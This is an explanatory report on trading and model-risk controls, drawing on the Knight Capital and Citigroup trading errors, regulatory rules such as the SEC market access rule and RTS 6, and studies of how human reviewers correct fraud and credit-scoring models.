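Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new router code for it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the runaway orders to this code, which reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers.

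Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installed the new code but missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 small parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million.

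Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's first repair made the problem worse. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version works correctly. Knight could have disconnected the router before looking for the cause, but it had no procedure for when to do so.

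### Citigroup: 58 million in the wrong field

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system let traders enter either the value of a basket of shares or the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

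According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the program used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which by coincidence was the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. The false default did the same kind of damage as a zero in a borrower's debts field. A program that lacks a price should leave the value blank or refuse to continue.

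The order system had hard limits, which a trader could not override, and soft limits, which gave warnings that a trader could dismiss. The orders it did not block then went to a trading algorithm with its own controls.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped orders in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
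| The trading algorithm did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm's controls suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads each order over the day, which probably prevented far greater damage. When the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted.

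### The 711 warnings

Before the orders were sent, the system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the full list. Sixty-five of the warnings concerned hard limits, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

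The most useful warning was about the basket's total value, which had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing prices it showed only that the system could not find the total.

A clearer window might not have helped. The system then asked for final confirmation, showing a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". In an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader dismissed a similar window and later said that such warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see many harmless warnings may start to dismiss them automatically.

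A firm can reduce this risk by combining related warnings into one. The trader could have received a single message that the basket was over 4,000 times the soft limit, with a request to retype its value. The firm should also record and review overrides. If traders override 990 of 1,000 warnings and all 990 orders prove correct, the limit is probably too low or based on poor data. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring soft-limit overrides in this order system and another.

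### Five layers of control

Trading firms use several controls in sequence because each one misses some errors. The table lists them in the order they can act on a trade.

| Control | What it measures | How fast it acts | Can a person override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, size and message limits | Each order, and how many messages the firm sends | Before the order leaves | A trader can dismiss a soft limit; releasing an order from a hard one needs special approval |
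| Position and loss limits | Trades made, open orders and losses | Before the next order, if the limit is linked to order entry | Someone outside the trading desk may raise the limit |
| Real-time alerts | Unusual trading, or a breached limit | Seconds, plus the time staff need to react | Yes, staff can ignore or dismiss an alert |
| Kill switch | Nothing; it cancels orders and stops new ones | At once, after a person or program triggers it | An authorised person can restart trading |
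| Reconciliation | Differences between the firm's records and those of exchanges and brokers | In real time if the data allow it, otherwise later | It stops nothing by itself, so staff have to act on the difference |

### Limits on price, size and messages

A price limit blocks orders too far from the market price. If a share trades at €100 and the limit is 5%, the system blocks purchases above €105 and sales below €95. Knight had a limit of 9.5%, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. A price limit also does little to stop a program that keeps sending orders at normal prices.

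Size limits would not necessarily have stopped Knight's router either, because thousands of small orders can each pass the limit, so firms also need a limit on repeated orders. In May 2021, a fault at Citigroup generated about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped the orders by 14:45. By then its system had generated 1,066,493 orders, or about half an hour's worth at that rate. A limit of 50 orders a second for each stock would have stopped the orders within the first second.

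Citigroup had a check for duplicate orders. Earlier in 2022, its staff had asked technologists to switch off other checks that an upstream system already performed, and a software bug disabled the duplicate check as well. The monitoring staff received no alerts because the alerts would have come from the disabled check. A firm can find such gaps by sending forbidden orders through a test copy of the whole system after each release. If the copy accepts the same order 100 times, the duplicate check is not working.

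The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. For each parent order, the comparison is

shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares ordered

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares. The router has bought 400 and has open orders for the other 100, so the control should refuse any further child order. This check would have stopped Power Peg at the first excess order, even if nobody knew why the router had failed. It has to run outside the router, because Knight's fault had disabled the router's own counter.

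### Position and loss limits

A position limit caps what the firm owns or owes as a result of all its trades. The firm has to count open orders too, since they can turn into positions at any moment. Suppose a desk has a limit of $50 million, shares worth $30 million and open orders to buy another $15 million. A new order for $10 million would bring the total to $55 million, so the system should refuse it. A system that ignored open orders, as Knight's position limits did, would calculate $40 million and let the order through.

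The firm also has to add purchases and short sales together instead of subtracting one from the other. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in total, but the difference between the two sides was only $0.35 billion.

Knight put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order into a separate account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, which would have taken the account past its limit in less than a second. But Knight had not linked the account to any control that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the market open but could not quickly tell where they came from.

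A loss limit can take effect later than a position limit, because a firm can build up a large position before the price moves against it. Knight had controls that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses exceeded a limit, but it had no such control for the router.

### Alerts and the people who receive them

At Citigroup, the trading algorithm's monitoring system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, within about six seconds of the first orders reaching the algorithm. The desk that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. The second desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market. It called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, but did not initially connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

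A second team was responsible for spotting disorderly markets, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the team should have received. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to notice the mistake. At 09:07 the trader checked the desk's overall position, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, and found a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing fast.

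The monitoring system should suspend the most extreme orders itself and then ask a person whether to resume them. Faster alerts alone would not have helped. At Knight's average loss of $170,000 a second, a five-second delay in an alert costs $850,000, while ten minutes of human hesitation costs $102 million. The system should also combine related alerts into one, as a bank would with simultaneous fraud alarms from many segments.

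### Kill switches and reconciliation

At Knight, cancelling the open orders would not have ended the problem, because the router kept sending new ones. A kill switch cancels open orders and blocks new ones, but it cannot undo completed trades, so a firm that uses it may still have a large position to sell.

The person watching the system must know when to use the switch and be allowed to use it. A firm might decide in advance that the router must be disconnected if unmatched trades exceed $2 million, and let any member of the monitoring team do it. The team also needs regular practice. At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders and finished at 09:10:30, three and a half minutes after checking the position. If the sales ran at an even pace, about $350 million of the $1.4 billion took place in that time.

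Reconciliation compares a firm's records of its orders and trades with those of exchanges and brokers. It would show, for example, that an exchange had recorded 1,200 shares bought when the firm's customers had ordered only 500. Knight's account for unmatched trades contained this kind of evidence, but it triggered no automatic action.

At Citigroup, the records could all have agreed, because every system correctly processed the wrong instruction. The error was visible only when the trade was compared with its purpose. A firm can require traders to link each hedge (a trade that offsets a client's trade) to the client's order, and block any hedge many times larger than that order.

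### Choosing a size limit

A size limit should stop mistakes without regularly stopping large orders that customers intend. An order of a given value can be harmless in one stock and disruptive in another, so firms often measure an order as a percentage of average daily volume, the average number of shares traded in a day.

Suppose a desk sends 50,000 correct orders a year. Half are smaller than 1% of daily volume, and the logarithm of order size follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. To test a limit, the firm multiplies each past order by ten, as if someone had typed an extra zero, and by a thousand, as if someone had mixed up units. It then counts how many of these errors the limit would stop.

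| Limit, as a share of daily volume | Correct orders stopped per year | Tenfold errors stopped | Thousandfold errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,370 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | About 115 | 18% | 99.8% |
| 100% | About 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 200% | One every four years | 0.6% | 91% |

A limit of 10% would interrupt the desk five or six times a day, and traders would soon get used to dismissing it. The firm could set a hard limit at 100% and a soft one at 30%. The soft limit would produce about one warning every two trading days, which is rare enough for a second person to check each flagged order. Most tenfold errors would still pass, because the resulting orders are no larger than some correct ones. A typical order would grow from 1% to 10% of daily volume, which may be expensive but is much less dangerous than Citigroup's error, which multiplied the order by more than 7,000.

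Some correct orders will exceed even the hard limit. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move a holding from another bank by selling and buying the same shares at the closing price. The holding was 1.5 times the stock's daily volume, and the exchange rejected the orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and sent one part before the closing auction ended, but they noticed the rejected sale too late. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. When a limit stops one half of a paired trade, the system should hold the other half until someone has dealt with both.

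A basket also needs a limit on its total value. Citigroup's hard limit was $2 billion for each stock, and it did not block 291 orders that were below it, with an average value of about $670 million. After the incident the firm lowered this limit to $250 million, but that alone would still allow a basket of 349 stocks to reach $87 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had set a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have blocked the entire basket. It would hardly have interfered with normal business, since it was almost 70 times what the London trader meant to sell. Citigroup introduced it in London eleven days after the error.

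Limits also become outdated. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup raised its limit for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error two years later. The FCA found that the old limit would have suspended more orders. It might not have suspended most of them, since the index fell by just over 4%. A temporary change should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

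Traders should not be able to change their own limits without approval. At Citigroup, traders in equity derivatives changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, but one large increase can make a limit useless.

### The US and EU rules

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop duplicate orders, orders that appear to be mistakes, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

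According to the SEC (2013), Knight broke this rule and paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the agency had brought under it. The firm had assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. That assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

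*Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that still exclude certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price limit excluded orders for the opening auction. Other firms rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work.

The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires price, value, volume and message limits, a kill switch, and a control that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must monitor trading, and real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. RTS 6 also exists in a UK version.

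RTS 6 allows a firm to release an order that a limit has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A correct order of 1.5 times daily volume could therefore go through, but a trader could not release a $444 billion basket alone. Firms must also test their systems every year with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months, which could reveal a monitoring screen that falls behind on busy days, as Knight's did.

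UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were weak. It also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but had not tested the path of an order through all of them. At least two of the failures arose in the connections between systems. The limit of 95% of daily volume applied to orders that went directly to an exchange but not to those that went through the trading algorithm, and the second monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts.

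The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate limits that were applied to orders before they were sent. Many applied these limits at their internal gateway, which blocked any order that broke one. However, some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the FCA required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

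The finding about limits is encouraging, but the FCA based its review on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. It does not report sending test orders through the firms' systems. Knight's own reviewers had also found its documents satisfactory a year before its router failed.

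## How well people review model decisions

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on human reviewers, who help only if they correct more errors than they add. Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, which means following a model's output despite available information that shows it is wrong. An analyst with this bias may overlook a fraud because the model gave it a low score, or block a genuine payment because the model gave it a high one. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a sound model, which people often develop after seeing a model make mistakes.

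*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts. This pattern suggests that fraud analysts should tend to follow the model too readily and loan officers should tend to override it too often, but the evidence from finance only partly fits.

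### Staff who saw wrong scores

Firms rarely publish what their staff did while a model was faulty, so the best field evidence comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was in the top few levels, the screen marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

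A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked only because of an error. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise.

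Staff therefore corrected many errors without knowing about the fault. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the model existed. Newer staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. Even the experienced staff investigated more than half of the wrongly marked cases, compared with about 45% of all cases, so the mark may have influenced them. The recalculated scores include some information that reached the records after the call, so the comparison may be less exact.

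### Fraud analysts with and without the score

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. All the payments had middling fraud scores, so the retailer would normally send them to a person for review. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation listing the six inputs that had affected the score most.

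In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% instead of raising it to 50%, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague.

| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
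| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Payments reviewed without explanations, per condition | 200 | 500 |
| Accuracy, data only | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy, data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy, data, score and explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 80.9% to 83.2% |
| Average time, data only | 59.5 seconds | 79.2 seconds |
| Average time, data and score | 44.6 seconds | 51.3 seconds |

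In the 2021 experiment, analysts were faster with the score, but their accuracy fell almost to that of a coin toss (p = 0.08). In the 2022 experiment, they were faster and more accurate with it (p = 0.03). The different fraud rates do not explain the reversal, because at the 2021 error rates, accuracy on the 2022 mix of payments would still have been lower with the score (about 72%) than without it (about 77%). Both experiments showed the conditions in a fixed order to only three people, so practice or boredom may have affected the results. Together they do not establish that a score causes automation bias in fraud review.

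Accuracy is again a poor measure, since approving every payment in the 2022 experiment would have been 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did with the score. They caught about half of the frauds with or without the score, but it mainly helped them block fewer genuine payments. Much of the time saved came from passing fewer cases to a senior colleague, because Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each case passed on.

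Explanations did not improve the analysts' decisions in 2022, and most slowed the analysts down. Explanations built from random or irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp, had similar results. Yet analysts felt surer with the real explanations. With one method, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. A bank therefore cannot judge how well human review works by asking reviewers how confident they feel.

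Explanations may be more useful when reviewers have more information. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which loan evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and explanations from the model.

### Lenders with more discretion

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 firms that sell goods on credit. Each firm used a credit-scoring company's model, which recommended a credit limit for every customer. In November 2018, a random half of the firms received a slider that let them raise or lower this limit within the system. The other firms saw no change, but many could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

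After the change, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more among firms with the slider. The gain came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, which the model had little information about. The extra discretion made no clear difference for public companies or for private companies with social media accounts.

Discretion led to worse payment records among customers with many competing suppliers. This may not have been a mistake, because a supplier may accept more risk to win business. Total orders did grow much faster at firms with the slider, but Costello and colleagues could not trace the new orders to particular customers. They followed payments for only two months after the month of the change, and they chose the customer groups without registering a plan in advance. Costello also served on the scoring company's advisory board.

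*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) finds almost no average benefit from human decisions on small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The lender's model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then interviewed the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and made the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on each loan with the profit they calculated for the model's recommendation.

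The loan officers did better than the model in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the money lent. They did better when they used information the model lacked, such as whether relatives would support the borrower. They did worse on complex applications, at busy hours, just before dinner, and when they had personal connections to the borrower. Officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues also did worse.

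The study covers only loans that officers approved. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them, so officers did not follow it blindly. Because the data exclude applications that officers refused, including any that the model would have approved, the study cannot show the full value of their judgement. It is also observational, and officers may have handled different kinds of loans when they were busy or tired.

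Other recent experiments are more favourable to reviewers. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study of investment advice conducted with a large European savings bank, found that bankers who reviewed AI advice did not override it inefficiently, as critics of human involvement had feared they would. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied loan evaluations in *The Power of Disagreement*. Loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when the researchers encouraged them to question the model's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

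Reviewers seem to help most when they have information the model lacks, but a bank still has to decide which cases are worth reviewing. The evidence does not support a general rule that people either follow models' recommendations or distrust them.

### Which payments to review

Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank €400, a wrongly blocked payment costs €15, and a review costs €5. Reviewers let through 10% of frauds and block 10% of genuine payments. For a payment with fraud probability p, the expected costs are

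let through = 400p

block = 15(1 − p)

review = 5 + 0.1 × 400p + 0.1 × 15(1 − p) = 6.5 + 38.5p

The bank should choose the cheapest of the three.

| Fraud probability | Let through | Block | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €4.0 | €14.9 | €6.9 | Let through |
| 8% | €32.0 | €13.8 | €9.6 | Review |
| 50% | €200.0 | €7.5 | €25.8 | Block |

Human review saves the bank money only when the probability of fraud is between about 1.8% and 15.9%. Below this range, fraud is so unlikely that a review costs more than it saves. Above it, the bank would lose more from frauds that reviewers mistakenly approve than it would save from genuine payments they correctly approve. The bank may still have to review some of these cases if customers have a legal right to request a review.

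The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If concept drift has raised the fraud rate among payments with a score of 8% to 16%, blocking each one costs €12.60 and reviewing it costs €12.70, so the bank would be slightly better off blocking them all.

### How worse reviewing changes the answer

Reviewers may make more errors as they tire. If they see the model's recommendation first, they may accept it without checking. Their average error rate can be misleading if they struggle with the same cases as the model. For example, a fraudster who copies a customer's normal purchases may fool both the reviewer and the model.

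The table shows the effect of each problem on its own. In the third row, reviewers accept the recommendation unchecked in half of the cases and have the usual 10% error rate in the rest. In the last row, they miss half of the frauds in the cases they receive but still block only 10% of genuine payments.

| Reviewers | Cost of review at 8% fraud probability | Range in which review pays |
|---|---|---|
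| Err in 10% of cases | €9.6 | 1.8% to 15.9% |
| Tired, err in 20% of cases | €14.2 | 2.5% to 7.6% |
| Accept the recommendation unchecked in half of cases | €14.2 | 3.2% to 6.5% |
| Miss half of the frauds | €22.4 | 3.2% to 4.0% |

Blocking a payment with an 8% fraud probability costs €13.8, so any one of these problems makes review a waste of money at that probability. If reviewers err in more than about a third of cases of either kind, review does not pay at any fraud probability.

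Showing the score can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. In the 2022 experiment, the average time fell by 35%. A similar saving would cut the cost of a review from €5 to about €3.2. Review at 8% would then pay for itself as long as reviewers accepted fewer than about 65% of recommendations unchecked, compared with 46% without the saving.

The fraud analysts in that experiment missed about half of the frauds, but their reviews probably still saved money because a missed fraud cost more than a wrongly blocked payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud cost the retailer three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked payment 0.8 times. At a fraud rate of 15%, letting every payment through would cost an average of 0.45 times the value of a payment. The errors analysts made when they could see the model's score cost about 0.31 times, if fraudulent and genuine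 payments were equally large. Reviewing a $100 payment would therefore save about $14, which is probably more than a minute of an analyst's time costs.

### When there are too few reviewers

A bank often has more cases in the review range than its staff can handle, so it should start with those where review saves the most compared with the best automatic action. In the example, the saving is €0.7 at a fraud probability of 2%, peaks at €6.6 at about 3.6%, where letting a payment through costs as much as blocking it, and falls to €4.2 at 8%. This means the bank should not simply review the highest scores first. That order suits the investigators in the earlier card study, who check payments that have already gone through.

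*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) examines limited reviewer capacity in fraud checks on bank account applications. A program generated the decisions of its 50 simulated analysts, who vary in their error rates, biases and reliance on the model's score. The results show how a review system would perform if people behaved in these ways, but not whether they do.

In the basic method, the system refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. Alves and colleagues counted each missed fraud as one unit of loss and each wrongful refusal as about 0.054 units, so one missed fraud equalled about 19 wrongful refusals.

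| Review system | Loss |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 |
| Mixed team, up to 20% of applications reviewed | About 755 |
| Mixed team, up to 50% reviewed | About 755 |
| Team that relies heavily on the model's score | About 815 |

Analysts' reviews cut the loss by about 18%, but by only 11% when the analysts relied heavily on the model's score. Raising the limit on reviews from 20% to 50% of applications made almost no difference, because the additional cases had lower scores and were less likely to be fraudulent. The loss doesn't include the cost of staff time, so a larger review team would be a bad investment.

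Alves and colleagues also tried to send each case to the analyst least likely to get it wrong. For the mixed team, this produced losses of about 780, more than random assignment did, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds to estimate each analyst's errors. One version of the method did better than random assignment when all the analysts relied heavily on the score, which made their errors easier to predict.

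When alerts suddenly double, a manager can halve the time for each review or leave half of the cases to the model. Suppose a team normally reviews 390 payments a day with a fraud probability of 8%, and now receives 780. Reviewing 390 at the normal pace saves about €1,650 compared with blocking them all. If the team reviews all 780 in half the time each, and its error rate rises from 10% to 25%, it saves nothing. At an error rate of 20%, the two choices save about the same amount. The bank needs to know how much its reviewers' error rate rises with speed, and can find out by timing them on cases with known answers.

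### Time and independent information

Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the model. If checking a payment takes three minutes and the target is one minute, reviewers can meet the target most easily by accepting the recommendation. Too many harmless alerts also discourage careful checking, as when the Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings without reading them all. Managers should also avoid rewarding speed or approvals alone. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count defaults explicitly in its officers' evaluations. Officers then made better use of their own information and most conflicts of interest did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm.

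A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and score has little basis for correcting the score. To learn more, a fraud analyst can call the cardholder, and a loan officer can ask an applicant about a gap in their income. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their average performance, but background information about the patient did.

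A bank can keep a reviewer's judgement independent by asking for a provisional decision before showing the model's score. The reviewer can then compare the two and explain any change to the decision. This takes longer, so the bank might use it for expensive cases and a random sample of the others.

Reviewers may also pay less attention when the model improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to try, so a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions by the person and the AI together. A bank should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again after upgrading a model.

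### Seeded cases and blind second reviews

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the bank places in a reviewer's normal queue. It might be a past fraud with new names and dates. The reviewer should not be able to tell that it is a test, and the system must discard the reviewer's decision before it affects a customer.

If a reviewer handles 400 cases a day and one in a hundred is a fraud seeded by the bank as a test, the bank collects 100 test results in 25 working days. A reviewer who misses 10% of frauds would miss about 10 of these, with a standard deviation of 3, while one who misses 20% would miss about 20, so the bank could usually tell the two apart. The bank also needs to seed genuine payments, because a reviewer who blocks everything would catch every seeded fraud.

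Seeded cases can measure automation bias directly. The bank takes 200 known frauds and shows reviewers a correct high score for a random half and a false low score for the rest. If reviewers miss 8 frauds in the first half and 30 in the second, the difference of 22 percentage points is about four standard errors, so the false scores are changing their decisions. The same test with genuine payments and false high scores would show how often reviewers block a customer because of the score. The bank can measure the opposite error by counting how often reviewers overrule correct scores.

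Seeded cases taken from past frauds may be easier than the frauds reviewers miss in practice, because somebody has already caught them. Blind second review instead gives a current case to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first decision. If each reviewer errs independently in 10% of cases, they will disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. A senior analyst can settle the disagreements without knowing who made which decision.

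Jesus and colleagues had all three analysts review about one in eight payments. On average, two analysts agreed 77% of the time without the model's score and 63% with it. Much of this agreement could be chance, since two people who each approved 77% of payments at random would agree about 65% of the time. The drop may also be partly chance, because the shared set was small.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If they miss the same tenth of frauds, comparing their decisions will not reveal those errors, but testing them with seeded cases of the same kind, for which the bank already knows the correct answer, would. A bank should use both second reviews and seeded cases, and report the results separately for difficult groups of cases, such as new customers or large payments.

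### Authority to stop the model

The child welfare staff could overrule the model in individual cases, and did so even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but correcting individual cases does not fix an underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the wrong inputs if the tool had shown them, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

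A bank can also monitor the model by tracking reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 blocked payments a week and normally reverse 100 of the blocks. The standard deviation is about 9.5, so 150 reversals in a week would be more than five standard deviations above normal. The cause could be a fault, drift or a change in how reviewers work. Scoring the same payments with both the live and approved versions of the model would check for a software fault, and a blind second review would show whether the reversals were correct.

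A bank has to record every override to assess how well people review model decisions. The credit-scoring system in Costello and colleagues' experiment did not save slider movements, so they had to infer use of the slider from the amount of credit each firm gave. A useful record includes the score, the recommended action, the reviewer's decision and the reason.

Someone on duty also needs the authority to act on a pattern in reversed payment blocks. If most of them involve one shop, the team leader might suspend automatic blocking for that shop and send its payments to reviewers or a simple set of rules. The bank should decide in advance how long the leader can do this without further approval, and how many extra cases the reviewers can take.

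## What supervisors and laws require

Few rules specify which monitor a bank must run or how often. The main US text on monitoring bank models is non-binding guidance. EU law requires human oversight of credit scoring, but its main duties take effect only in December 2027. Binding rules, such as the SEC's market access rule and the EU's RTS 6, already require controls on trading orders.

### The US guidance of April 2026

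For fifteen years, US banks based their model risk management on a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13 and withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models on the same day.

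Outcomes analysis, one of two ways the guidance describes of checking a model in use, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the errors stay outside limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. In the earlier scorecard example, the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default, but 4.5% did in a bad year, which is 50% more than predicted. A bank would have to respond if its limit were 20% but not if it were 60%, and the agencies don't say which limit is right.

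Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. How often a bank should check depends partly on the model's materiality, meaning its purpose and how much business depends on it. A scorecard for $5 billion of mortgages therefore needs closer monitoring than one for $5 million of staff loans.

Banks should also validate and monitor models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance counts data and parameter values as vendor products, so it would apply to the attributes Equifax sold as well as to its scores.

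The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can apply to smaller banks with many models or complex ones. The guidance defines a model as a complex method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes software that follows fixed rules. It would usually not cover the rules that fraud investigators write by hand or an order router like Knight's.

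### What the old text asked for

SR 11-7 was much more specific about monitoring.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Review every model at least once a year | Depends on the model, new data and materiality |
| Inputs | Verify that internal and external data are still accurate and complete | Consider whether the data are still relevant |
| Program code | Let only approved people change it, and log every change | No specific instruction |
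| Overrides | Record the reasons, and check whether overrides improve results | No specific instruction |
| Slow outcomes | Use early-warning measures soon after launch | Choose an approach that suits the available data |

Several of the missing instructions concern failures described earlier. Equifax's error came from a code change, and the credit-scoring company in Costello and colleagues' experiment did not save its users' overrides. The old wording also had gaps, such as protecting a model's code but not parameters in a database, which were allegedly changed at Two Sigma, which is not a bank.

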